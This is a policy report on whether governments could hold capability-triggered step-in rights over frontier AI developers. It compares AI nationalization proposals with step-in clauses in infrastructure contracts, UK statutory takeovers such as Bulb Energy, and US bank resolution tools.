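# Step-in rights and capability-triggered state control of AI developers

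## What it means for a state to step in at an AI developer

A step-in right is a right, fixed in advance by contract or law, to take over some or all of an operation when stated conditions are met. Governments write such rights into contracts for roads and hospitals, and bank regulators have similar powers over failing banks. This report is about whether a government could hold such a right over the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence, with control passing to the state in stages as their systems reach set levels of capability. No known law or bill goes that far. Much of what can be said about the full arrangement is therefore inferred from parts that exist in other industries or that politicians have proposed.

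Suppose that a company finishes training a new AI model, and government testers try it on a practice copy of a well-defended corporate network. It breaks in without human help in nine out of ten attempts. A law that Congress passed two years earlier sets that result as a threshold, so a federal official immediately gains the right to decide who may use the model. The official admits only the firms that maintain hospital and power-grid software, so that they can find their own vulnerabilities first. The company's shareholders keep their shares, its staff keep working, and its older models remain available to customers.

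The company in this story is a frontier developer, meaning one that trains models at or near the highest level of capability, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The official most needs to control the model weights, which are files containing the numbers that training produces and that make up a working model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power (in practice, a great many specialized chips in a data center) can run the model. An order about who may use the model is therefore only as effective as the control over the weights and the machines. If a thief has already copied the weights to a server abroad, the official's new right does little to limit who can use the model.

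The test result is a capability threshold, a defined level of what a model can do. Laws more often use quantities that are easier to measure, such as a company's revenue or the amount of computation used in training, but these are weaker evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

In 2026 Anthropic held its Claude Mythos model back from general release because the model was so good at finding flaws in software, and gave it to selected partners responsible for critical systems. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that a lab which does this has conceded the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities matter too much for an ordinary product launch. But Anthropic conceded only that somebody had to choose the users, and it chose them itself. The disagreement is over whether a public official should make that choice.

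### Control and ownership

Nationalization, strictly speaking, is the transfer of a company's ownership to the state. In debates about AI, the word is used for at least four arrangements, and people who seem to be arguing about one are often talking about another.

Under ordinary regulation, the company runs itself and follows rules. In the imagined case, it would have to test the model, report the score, and perhaps wait for permission before release. Operational control goes further, because the state makes some of the company's decisions. The official who draws up the list of users has operational control only over access to one model. Under temporary custody, the state or somebody it appoints holds the weights and runs the machines for a time, and must later return them. Under ownership, the state holds the shares or assets, takes the profits and losses, and has no duty to return anything.

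Governments have often taken control of companies without taking ownership. In 2008 the US government installed new chief executives at the giant mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while private investors continued to hold stock in both. A government can also hold a "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions but may be worth almost nothing as an investment. The Trump administration has rights of this kind in U.S. Steel. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, the administration used them to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

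State control over AI companies could grow while the companies stay in private hands, which AI governance researchers call soft nationalization. In their account, the US government has many measures available and uses stronger ones as its national security concerns grow. The mildest include reporting duties and resident inspectors like those at nuclear plants. Stronger measures include security clearances for researchers, permits for large training runs, government seats on the board and a government-held switch that can shut a model off. The last resort is to buy the company outright.

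The main reason for this is cost. Several of the companies that own frontier labs are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and the labs are so entangled with the rest of the business that separating one would be legally and practically difficult. The government also wants only certain kinds of control, such as keeping dangerous weights away from foreign spies or having first use of a hacking tool. It has no obvious need to own a chatbot's subscription business. If a permit and a few inspectors can provide the control it wants, ownership would add a large and unnecessary expense.

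The cost argument works as a prediction for as long as officials regard AI as one important industry among others. Critics have pointed out that a government that believed superintelligence was close, and might escape control, would not be deterred by a trillion-dollar price or a few years of lawsuits. They seem to be right. The argument shows that government ownership is a poor way to address the worries governments have had so far, but it is little help in predicting what they would do if badly frightened.

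A state can also own part of an AI developer without controlling it. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends small public stakes, held in a separate fund, with voting rights capped or suspended. The public would share in the profits, but the state would have no say over a model's output. Kalash fears that a government will be lenient with a company it partly owns, so the proposal includes hard rules against any immunity from antitrust or liability law.

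"Soft nationalization" has two meanings. Adam Thierer's paper for the R Street Institute uses it to mean partial ownership, through equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. This report follows the researchers in using it to mean state control. Kalash's passive stake is soft nationalization in Thierer's sense but barely counts in the researchers' sense. The reverse is true of the imagined official with the list of users.

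### Who wants the state to take over, and when

The most detailed proposal is U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced on June 18, 2026. It would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in newly issued stock, that would give the Treasury half of each company's shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, halving every existing owner's percentage stake. If the company later issued more stock, for instance to pay its engineers, it would owe the public a matching amount.

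A commission of seven would vote the shares and send directors to the company's board. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, with no more than four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The directors they send could not be sued for putting worker welfare or public safety ahead of the other shareholders' returns. With half of the votes, the commission could block most things that need a majority but would fall just short of being able to force them through, which fits the stated purpose. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, he argues that AI rests on the collective knowledge of humanity and that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". He also cares about the money, and a 5% annual payout from a $7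 trillion fund would come to a little over $1,000 a person.

Sanders's plan formally depends on a trigger, but the big labs met it long ago. The tax applies only to companies whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, so for Anthropic the bill is a transfer of half the company. The trigger also isn't based on danger. The bill mentions a technical threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training, but only to help define which businesses count as AI services, and a chip maker or data-center operator can qualify without training any model. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican Congress. Unless it passes, it will lapse when that Congress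 ends in January 2027.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes a government takeover only if investors conclude that the labs will never be profitable and the companies collapse. Schneier and Sanders argue that a frontier model is very expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a better one appears, while open and Chinese competitors a few months behind give similar models away. After a takeover, research would go to something like the existing national laboratories, and the data centers would become utilities, like public water or power, under local or regional ownership. Executives and investors would get no golden parachute, and researchers would move to civil-service pay or leave.

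The essay does offer a conditional plan, but a loose one, because it never defines failure. Failure could mean an 80% fall in the share price, or it could require bankruptcy. The condition is also financial, which is a bigger problem for anyone worried about what the models can do. A lab that had just built the hacking model in the imagined case, and had customers queueing for it, would be the least likely to meet that condition.

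The same two writers are wary of public shares in a healthy company. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), on Schneier on Security, warns that a government that held AI stocks would have reason to remove regulations and suppress competition on the companies' behalf. This is consistent with their other position, because a state that owns all of a failed company has no share price to protect, while one that owns half of a booming company has a very valuable stake.

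Other writers on the left have also tied nationalization to a crash. *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that if taxpayers rescue the industry when its bubble bursts, they should own it. *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), also in Jacobin, takes the opposite view. It describes AI as a weapon for cheapening labor and concentrating power, and argues that a new owner would not change that.

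The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the state to take over AI companies without waiting for a capability trigger. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), published on October 30, Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. The column criticizes a draft bill from Anthropic that, by Ackerman's account, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or to do $1 billion of damage. Some readers took the column for a bailout plan. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman answered that the owners should get nothing and proposed using the Defense Production Act. That law lets the president direct private production for national defense, and Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that the Defense Department had threatened Anthropic with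 it. Using it to take whole companies without compensation would stretch the law considerably. Ackerman calls the matter a "sovereignty question", and on that view test results would not affect the case for nationalization, because the wrong people would own the technology whether or not it had crossed a threshold.

Thierer's opposition is just as general. In the R Street paper, he argues that officials with a stake in AI would have to decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that firms would then put their effort into pleasing officials. His best evidence is an old case, the Civil Aeronautics Board. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter chose to run the agency, found it so captive to the airlines it regulated that he helped abolish it. Thierer also expects state control to weaken the United States against China and, worst of all, to give politicians influence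 over what AI systems say. He prefers broad taxes and general rules.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, shares that last fear. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports his warning that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. Sacks imagines a central government AI that could rewrite history, watch citizens and make benefits depend on approved behavior. Later the same day, Trump told reporters he was discussing a "partnership" with the AI companies, in which the public might receive a share. The Trump administration already held stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute count that Lichtenberg cites.

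Much of this criticism is aimed at permanent ownership or a standing partnership between the state and a whole industry. A right to decide who may use one hacking model is much narrower, and it need not include any power over the company's other models' output about an election. Thierer and Sacks could fairly reply that powers like this expand, as they did at the steel plant in Illinois, where a special stake in a merger became a say over a single factory.

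Only the proposals about a crash would have the state wait for a specific event before stepping in. None of the proposals here would have the state take over because a model passed a test.

### The parts of a conditional scheme

A law for the imagined case would need six parts, and the existing proposals supply them unevenly.

A step-in right needs a trigger written so that the company and the official can both tell whether it has occurred. "Breaks into this practice network in nine attempts out of ten" is usable, but "poses an unacceptable risk" leaves too much room for argument. The right also needs someone to declare that the trigger has occurred, and a company facing the loss of its best product will want that person to be hard for a president to pressure. Sanders's commissioners, with their fixed terms and protection from dismissal, are one attempt to meet that need.

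The law has to list the official's powers. If it lets her choose the model's users, it also has to specify whether she may move the weights to a government data center or stop the company from training a successor. If the law leaves out such points, each side will interpret the omission in its own favor. The law also has to name an operator, since authority over a model does not give an official the staff to run it. Under Sanders's bill, the company's managers stay in place under a changed board. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would hand the work to public laboratories and utilities, which is a much bigger job.

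Neither Ackerman's proposal nor Sanders's would pay the owners anything. Sanders's would take half the company as a tax. A temporary right over one model raises the different question of what the owners lose while customers cannot buy it, and who makes up the loss.

The last part is the exit, or step-out, which returns control when the reason for stepping in has ended. Neither Sanders nor Ackerman seeks one. Exit is fairly simple for a toll road, because the operator comes back once the fault is repaired. A model that can break into networks will still be able to do so next year, and its test score will never drop back below the threshold. But software firms will patch the holes, and other developers will catch up. If free models trail the leading labs by only a few months, as Schneier and Nathan Sanders believe, then within a year anybody might be able to download something just as capable,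 and keeping this one under guard would protect nobody. An exit clause for an AI model would therefore have to depend on these outside changes and could not simply reverse the trigger.

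## Step-in clauses in infrastructure contracts

A public-private partnership is a long contract under which a private company builds or runs something the public needs, such as a hospital, a prison or a road. Investors usually set up a company for that one project, and it borrows most of the money the project needs. The company earns the money back over the following decades from regular fees that a public authority pays or from users, as on a toll road. When the contract ends, the authority commonly takes over the building or road.

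Throughout those years, the authority may have a legal duty to patients or prisoners while somebody else runs the building. The step-in clause addresses this problem. The British Treasury's draft standard form, *Standardisation of PF2 Contracts* (2012), sets out a full version. The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) adapts much of its wording for governments elsewhere. Britain stopped signing new contracts of this kind in 2018, but many existing ones still have years to run.

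### The clause in order

Suppose that a company runs a hospital building for £1 million a month, and the heating fails in January.

The authority may step in if it "reasonably believes" that it needs to act because of an emergency, a statutory duty, or a serious risk to health, safety, property or the environment. An emergency has to disrupt normal operation and require the emergency services. A ward of cold patients would qualify as a serious health risk without meeting the stricter test for an emergency. The authority never has to step in, and HM Treasury intends the right only for urgent, short-lived problems that the authority can solve better than the company.

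The authority then gives the company written notice of what it will do, why, from what date and for how long, and, as far as possible, how the company's own work will be affected. The World Bank's version lets the authority act first and send the notice afterwards if there is no time.

The company normally gets a chance to fix a failure only if the failure is its own fault. If it neglected the boilers, the authority must normally report the breach and allow the agreed time for repairs before stepping in. If a river flooded the boiler room, there is no breach to cure, so the authority can step in immediately. Ending the whole contract takes longer. For a serious breach, the Treasury form suggests 60 days from the termination notice, and the company can use the first 30 to propose a repair plan.

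After stepping in, the authority does what the notice described and anything else that reasonably follows from it. The company must help, and it keeps running the unaffected parts of the hospital. In some Australian states, the company also gives the authority an irrevocable power of attorney in advance, so that officials can act in its name without asking for a signature during a crisis. Its subcontractors have to accept the arrangement too, because the authority would struggle to run the heating if the firm that services the boilers could refuse to deal with anyone but the company.

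How much the authority pays also depends on fault. If it spends £200,000 on temporary boilers and engineers after a flood, it still pays the company the full £1 million, so the month costs it £1.2 million. If the company's neglect caused the problem, the authority deducts its £200,000 and pays the company £800,000. The Dutch model allows contractual step-in only after a default and adds a surcharge to the costs. French contracts sometimes cap what the company must pay, for example at 15% of the project price.

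These terms are negotiated, and people dispute them. The *Joint Submission to the World Bank on the Draft 2019 Guidance* (IISD, Foley Hoag, OSI and HBS, 2019) argues that the previous edition of the guidance divided risks and rewards unevenly between companies and governments.

During the step-in, the company is not liable for failing to do work that the authority has taken over. If the company was not at fault and the authority's work falls below the standard of a skilled operator, the authority must cover the company's direct losses. Problems can also appear later, for example if the authority's engineers install an unfamiliar type of boiler and it breaks down after three years. The World Bank reports that most contracts leave that risk with the company if its default caused the step-in, and with the authority if the company had nothing to do with the cause.

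To step out, the authority needs to do little more than give another notice, of at least five working days in the World Bank's sample clause. The company then resumes its duties. Some Australian states require the authority to step out once the danger has passed, but elsewhere the contract may let the authority choose the date. If the company still hasn't remedied its breach, the authority can resume the default procedure and end the contract.

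### The lenders' turn

The company's lenders also have a step-in right, but theirs is meant to protect their loans. They can rarely sell a hospital to recover a loan, so they depend on the monthly fee, which stops if the authority ends the contract. They therefore sign a separate "direct agreement" that requires the authority to warn them before it terminates the contract for the company's default. HM Treasury suggests 90 days' warning once a building is operating and 120 during construction.

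In that time the lenders can pay what the company owes the authority and appoint a representative to exercise the company's rights alongside it. The authority then can't terminate the contract for earlier failures as long as someone is making a reasonable effort to fix them, but it can for new ones. The lenders may also transfer the contract to a replacement company that the authority approves, or withdraw on 30 days' notice.

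When both the lenders and the public authority have a right to step in, the lenders typically go first, according to the World Bank. That order makes sense when a business is failing, because the authority doesn't have to step in if the lenders rescue it. It would be dangerous in a hospital without heating, so the Treasury form keeps the authority's emergency right separate and warns against letting the lenders' protections restrict it. In Australia, the lenders expressly agree that the authority's step-in takes priority over their own enforcement.

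There appears to be no published count of how often authorities use these clauses. The best-known British case is Birmingham prison, which was run by the security company G4S. The Ministry of Justice stepped in in August 2018, after inspectors found that staff had lost control. It planned to stay for six months but extended the period, then ended the contract in 2019 and took the prison back permanently. G4S paid £9.9 million towards the costs.

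### Takeovers under a statute

Parliament can also write a power of this kind into law. The Railways Act 1993 required the British transport secretary to keep passenger trains running when a private franchise ended with no successor, whereas contractual step-in is optional for the authority. The department kept a public company, known as the operator of last resort, ready to run them.

The government has twice taken over train services on the line from London to Edinburgh. National Express had promised the government more than the line could earn, and gave it up in November 2009. A public operator ran the trains until early 2015 and paid the government about £1 billion. Stagecoach and Virgin then took over, promising £3.3 billion over eight years, but they had also bid too much. On June 24, 2018, the government ended their contract and transferred the line to a new public operator, London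 North Eastern Railway. The transport secretary said the two companies had lost almost £200 million. The government did not receive the larger payments they had promised for later years.

The line is still publicly run. A 2024 act made public operation the rule for franchises as they end, so the operator of last resort has become the normal operator. The state gave up control in 2015 because ministers at the time wanted a private operator, but later ministers did not want one.

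Bulb Energy, a gas and electricity supplier with 1.5 million customers, failed in November 2021 as wholesale prices soared. The regulator, Ofgem, usually moved a failed supplier's customers to a competitor, but Bulb was too large for that. Ofgem got the government's consent and asked the High Court to put Bulb into special administration. According to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, this was the first time the regime had been used for an energy supplier. From November 24, three court-appointed administrators from the advisory firm Teneo ran Bulb, with a statutory duty to keep customers supplied at the lowest practicable cost.

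Energy supply continued, and Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, reported no significant change in service. But the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) also shows how far the government, which was paying, controlled the administrators. Their appointment by a court kept ministers out of the daily running of the company, but the government still made the company's largest commercial decision. Before the administrators took office, officials had decided that the administrators should buy energy a day ahead instead of fixing prices in advance. Ofgem advised fixing at least some. Prices moved favourably, and Teneo estimated that taking this risk saved £240.7 million.

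It took 13 months to move the customers out of administration. The administrators' bankers approached 77 possible buyers but received only one final bid, from Octopus Energy, a competitor. Octopus paid £113 million for the customers, who moved to it on December 20, 2022. The government also had to lend Octopus's new subsidiary over £1 billion and pay for the customers' energy until the end of March. The National Audit Office put total public funding at £3.02 billion before repayments, and advisers' fees at £52.7 million by January 2023.

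The government recovered almost all of the money. The BBC's *Octopus to repay £3bn to taxpayers for Bulb rescue* attributes the fall in the expected bill to cheaper wholesale energy. Octopus had repaid the last installment by October 2024, according to Sky News' *Octopus Energy sparks £1.5bn profit for UK from Bulb rescue* (2024). The profit in that headline, which Stone's *Octopus wraps up Bulb acquisition with £3bn payment to government* also reports, is hard to reconcile with the government's account. Utility Week quotes a letter in which the energy department's most senior official put the recovery at a little over 99% of what the government was owed, with about £6.1 million outstanding. The Public Accounts Committee reported that energy customers were expected to cover any shortfall.

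### A trigger without a breach

All of these arrangements cover a known service. Officials know how warm a ward should be and whether the trains are running, so they can tell when the service has failed and when it has been restored. Most are also triggered by a failure. A fault-based trigger requires the company to have breached a duty, as G4S did, whereas a capability-based trigger, such as a model's score on a hacking test, depends only on what the company has made. A developer may therefore cross the threshold because its research succeeded, even if it has obeyed every law and run every test carefully.

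Infrastructure contracts also let the authority step in when the company has done nothing wrong, for example when a boiler room floods. This is a better model for a capability trigger than step-in for a company's failures, such as neglecting the boilers. It is also more expensive, because a government that copied it would have to pay enough compensation, including for lost sales, to leave the developer about as well off as if the government had never stepped in.

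The resemblance is weaker on duration. A step-in prompted by a flood can end when the water recedes, but a model keeps its abilities. The World Bank advises the authority to consider ending the contract under its other provisions if a step-in looks likely to last indefinitely. By that standard, open-ended control of a model that can hack isn't really a step-in. To count as one, it would need a fixed term or regular reviews at which the official had to justify staying.

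The purpose also differs, because the authority steps into a hospital to keep the service running for patients, while the official with the hacking model wants to cut off most users. Refusing access takes less skill than running a power supplier, but the official may also have to operate the model for approved users. The World Bank warns that step-in may not suit a project where the authority lacks the expertise and can't hire it. Bulb's customers could go to a competitor, but the only qualified replacement operator for a frontier model might be another frontier developer, which would then hold its rival's most valuable secret.

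A chance to cure also makes little sense for a capability, since the developer could remove the capability only by deleting or weakening the model. Legislators could avoid this problem by making the threshold trigger a duty instead of a takeover. A developer whose model passed the hacking test would have, say, 30 days to protect the weights to a stated standard, and the official could step in only if the developer failed. Notice, cure and step-out would then work much as they do in a hospital contract. But a thief might need only hours to copy the weights, so the official would still need an emergency power during those 30 days.

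This two-stage version would satisfy somebody whose main worry is that the company will be careless. But somebody who thinks a private company shouldn't choose who uses such a model, however careful it is, would accept only a pure capability trigger.

### Contract, license or statute

The easiest place to put an AI step-in right is a procurement contract, because the government can ask for one whenever it buys something. The UK government's *Model Services Contract* (2025) already includes step-in rights, along with a procedure for repair plans and a remedial adviser, an outside expert who helps a struggling supplier. Such a clause would bind only a developer that chose to sell to the government, and normally only for the service it sold. If a ministry bought access to the hacking model, the clause could let it take over its own installation, but not the copy that serves banks or foreign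 customers. A developer that disliked the terms could decline the contract, but the government would have more bargaining power if it offered something the developer badly needed, such as public land and guaranteed electricity for a data center.

Requiring a license to train or release models above a certain level would reach further, because the regulator could make step-in a condition for every developer, including those that sell nothing to the state. Neither Britain nor the United States requires a formal license to train a model, so legislators would have to create one. Licensing can also fail. The National Audit Office's report *The energy supplier market* found that Ofgem's approach to licensing and monitoring suppliers had raised both the risk and the cost of their failures. Similarly, an AI regulator that rarely tested models might not know when to use its step-in right.

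Step-in rights are hard to use when the developer depends on outside companies, whether the rights come from a contract or a license. A developer may rent its computers from a cloud company that never signed the government's contract and holds no AI license. If the developer stops paying, or the cloud company prefers to deal with its usual customer, the official may be unable to run the model. Infrastructure contracts handle this by requiring the company to get its subcontractors' agreement in advance. An AI contract or license could require the same, but this would work only if the developer had made proper arrangements with every important supplier.

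A statute can directly bind suppliers, creditors and developers that never applied for a license. It can also give a court a role and provide a way to transfer a business to a new owner. A statutory scheme moved Bulb's supply license, customers and some of its debts to the new company. The statute also let the government plan to recover any shortfall from energy customers, who had not agreed to cover it. An AI step-in right that covered the imagined case would almost certainly need a statute, with licenses or contracts setting the practical details.

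Even a statute mostly binds people and machines within the country's reach. Bulb's customers lived in Britain and got their energy through British pipes and wires. A developer can keep model weights in several countries, and one country's law gives its officials no practical way to switch off a server in another without help from the server's owner or the local government.

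## Bank resolution and living wills

American banking law already lets officials take control of a private company in stages as a number on its balance sheet worsens. The final stage is resolution, in which a public authority handles a failing bank under special law, outside ordinary bankruptcy. Officials have plenty of experience with it. In *Too Scared to Use*, the law professor Jeffery Zhang (2026) counts 3,520 bank failures since 1933, when Congress created the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

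Ordinary bankruptcy is too slow for a bank. In the decades before 1933, it took about six years to wind up a failed bank, and depositors got back only part of their money. Anyone who heard a rumor of trouble therefore had good reason to withdraw everything immediately, and enough withdrawals could make a sound bank fail. The FDIC removes most of that fear by insuring deposits, now up to $250,000, from a fund that banks pay into. If a bank fails owing more than it owns, the fund bears much of the loss, so the FDIC has a financial reason to want failing banks closed early.

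### Triggers on a balance sheet

Before the 1990s, regulators were free to do little about a bank they knew was in trouble. In 1991 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases and concluded that regulators should have been tougher in 37 of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026), many troubled banks stayed open through the 1980s while their losses grew.

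Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five categories by their capital, which is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts. The regulator must act when a bank falls into one of the lower categories. The law uses several measures of capital, some of which adjust for how risky a bank's loans are, but the simplest is capital as a share of total assets.

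| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital and must limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The regulator must add at least one stronger measure, such as ordering a sale of shares or new directors |
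| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | The regulator must normally appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

Suppose a bank has $10 billion in assets and owes its depositors $9.4 billion. Its capital is $600 million, or 6% of its assets. If borrowers default on $250 million of loans, capital falls to about 3.6% and the bank has to file a plan. Another $100 million of losses takes it to 2.6%, and the regulator might then replace the directors. A further $100 million takes it to 1.6%, which starts the 90 days. The bank's assets still exceed its debts by $150 million, so if the regulator closes it promptly, the insurance fund should lose little or nothing.

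In practice the triggers tend to take effect too late. Capital falls only when a bank records a loss, and examiners often know about the bad loans or bad managers well before then. *The Use of Capital Ratios to Trigger Intervention in Problem Banks*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in 1996, found that the triggers were likely to identify problem banks only after examiners had. In 2011 GAO found that regulators had often ignored early signs of trouble, or had acted only in the last days before a bank hit a trigger or failed.

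According to *Fixing prompt corrective action*, studies of the 2008 financial crisis even found a higher average loss rate at failed banks than before the triggers existed. This comparison is weaker evidence than the findings on timing, because the crisis was unusually severe and because the comparison leaves out any bank that survived by raising new capital in response to nearing a trigger.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies, shows that a capital trigger can fail to flag a bank that is about to collapse. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, and it put over 40% of them into bonds and other securities that it meant to hold until they matured. When interest rates rose, those securities lost market value, but accounting rules let the bank keep them on its books at about what it had paid. SVB therefore still counted as "well" capitalized just before it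 collapsed, as the consultancy Federal Financial Analytics (2023) points out.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that regulators had raised concerns as early as 2018 at SVB and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. They did not escalate the concerns in time, and the Federal Reserve's procedures often gave examiners no measurable criteria for doing so. GAO asked Congress to add triggers based on factors such as interest-rate risk and poor management. As of February 2026, Congress had not acted.

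### Receivership, sale and the bridge bank

When a bank fails, the agency that chartered it closes it and appoints a receiver, nearly always the FDIC. Shareholders have no vote, and the courts have only a small role. The FDIC must choose the option that will cost the insurance fund least. In about 71% of failures it has sold the bank's business to another bank, and the failed bank typically closes on a Friday evening and reopens on Monday under the buyer's name. Shareholders are last in line for whatever money remains and usually get nothing.

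A large bank may take longer to sell, in which case the FDIC can charter a temporary bridge bank to take over its operations and contracts until a buyer appears. Customers keep access to their accounts, but they can also move their money elsewhere. In *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (2025), Travis Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, compares the bridge bank to a "melting ice cube". He cites IndyMac, a mortgage lender that failed in 2008. Depositors withdrew almost $3 billion from its government-run successor in two weeks. Hill would rather the FDIC sell a failed bank over the first weekend and keep the bridge bank as a fallback.

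Officials can also set aside the least-cost rule if following it would endanger the wider economy. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend this, and the Treasury secretary must agree after consulting the president. Other banks repay any loss through a special charge. Officials used this exception five times in 2008 and 2009, never for a bank in receivership. For example, they used it to back a guarantee of $306 billion of Citigroup's assets while Citigroup stayed open. Congress has since limited the exception to banks in receivership.

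### Living wills and the orderly liquidation authority

Several of the companies the government rescued in 2008, including the insurer AIG, were not banks, so the FDIC had no power to take them over. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created two tools to try to prevent a repeat.

A living will is a plan a bank must file showing how it could be wound down in an orderly way. Under Dodd-Frank, the parent companies of the largest banks, now generally those with over $250 billion in assets, must explain how they could go through ordinary bankruptcy without endangering the financial system. The plan sets out the company's ownership structure, its debts and the operations that other firms depend on. If the Federal Reserve and the FDIC find the plan inadequate and the company does not fix it, the regulators can demand more capital or restrict growth. After two more years, they can make the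 company sell parts of its business. In an early GAO study that Zhang cites, preparing a plan cost between $500,000 and $105 million a year.

The second tool, the orderly liquidation authority, is for a company whose bankruptcy would do too much damage. Using it requires approval from two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, two-thirds of the FDIC's board and the Treasury secretary, who must consult the president. Regulators call this procedure the "three keys". The company must be in default or in danger of it, with no private rescue available. The FDIC plans to seize only the top parent company. The subsidiaries would keep operating under a new parent set up by the FDIC, while the old parent's shareholders and unsecured creditors would take the losses. The authority does not cover insured banks, which the FDIC can already take over.

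Nobody has ever turned the three keys. Zhang observes in *The Mike Tyson Theory of Financial Regulation* that both tools remained unused fifteen years after the act.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it needed to raise money to cover billions of dollars in losses. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers rushed to withdraw their money. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday and appointed the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC first set up a special bank to give insured depositors their money. Customers at similar banks were also withdrawing, and by Sunday evening officials had invoked the exception to the least-cost rule and promised to protect every deposit at SVB and Signature. The FDIC moved SVB's deposits into a bridge bank and sold the business to First-Citizens Bank two weeks later. The Federal Reserve also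 offered emergency loans to the whole banking sector.

The rescue covered uninsured depositors but not shareholders. The FDIC estimates that covering the depositors will cost $16.7 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the agency charged 110 other banks to recover the money. The Congressional Research Service also raises the possibility that other banks could have withstood the withdrawals on their own, which would have made the guarantee unnecessary, though officials could not have known that on the Sunday.

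Zhang's description of SVB as a perfect opportunity to use the Dodd-Frank tools is only partly fair. The orderly liquidation authority could have applied to SVB's parent company but not to the insured bank. SVB had filed its 2022 living will under a separate FDIC rule for banks, and the plan's options included selling the whole bank, which is close to what eventually happened. The FDIC used the established tools of receivership, a bridge bank and a sale, but the guarantee and the emergency loans were improvised, and they did much to stop the panic.

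Credit Suisse is a better example. The Swiss regulator approved its emergency plans as "effective and ready to implement" a year before the bank collapsed. Instead of using those plans, the authorities pushed it into a merger with UBS, the country's other giant bank. UBS got access to about $108 billion from the central bank and a government guarantee against some losses. The authorities denied Credit Suisse's shareholders a vote, threatened to remove its board and waived antitrust law. They also wiped out $17 billion of its bonds but left the shareholders with something, although shareholders normally take losses before bondholders.

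The Swiss had time to prepare, and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded afterwards that the authorities had been in a position to carry out the plan. The Swiss finance minister agreed that it was legally possible but said that "the economic damage would be considerable". But the plan had at least one flaw. It required some of the bank's bondholders to take losses so that the bank could continue, and Hill reports that American securities regulators foresaw legal challenges to imposing those losses on investors in the United States.

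### Were the plans worth making?

Zhang has two explanations for why officials keep leaving their tools unused. First, the orderly liquidation authority deals with one company at a time, so it cannot calm a panic about all of them. Deposit insurance and emergency lending can, because they cover every bank. Second, officials can't easily tell on the first weekend whether the problem is limited to one bank or affects them all. SVB, for example, had an unusual business, but every bank's bonds had lost value.

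The second explanation is that officials are afraid to use a new procedure, because getting it wrong might cause a recession, while a bailout has worked before. People with money at stake also loudly demand a bailout. David Sacks, who later warned against nationalizing AI companies, was one of them. On the day SVB closed, he wrote "Stop this crisis NOW" and called on the government to protect all depositors.

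Zhang proposes that officials practice on failures that frighten them less. Congress could extend the Dodd-Frank tools to companies with perhaps $25 billion in assets, which would cover at least 85 bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve improved with practice. It took nine months to set up six emergency lending programs in the 2008 crisis, but with those as templates it set up thirteen in two months during the pandemic. The FDIC's routine weekend closures of small banks also suggest that practice helps. It is less certain that a few medium-sized cases would give officials the nerve to close a giant bank.

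Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, thinks much of the planning is wasted effort. In *Remarks of Jonathan V. Gould*, Gould (2026) most strongly criticizes the plans that the FDIC requires from banks themselves, the kind SVB filed. He says that "the business of banking does not include planning for one's failure" and objects to the FDIC asking a bank how the FDIC should do its own job. Congress never explicitly authorized these plans, and the rule requiring them also gives the FDIC a way to influence how a healthy bank organizes its business.

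Gould accepts that the Dodd-Frank plans make more sense, because a company's managers do take part in an ordinary bankruptcy. But he finds them far too long to use in an emergency, and would ask for new ones only every five to ten years. He also complains that regulators kept changing what they wanted. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, based on expectations they had never published. He would rather the FDIC worked on getting better at selling failed banks. In a June statement, his agency, the OCC (2026), dismisses resolution planning as a "compliance exercise".

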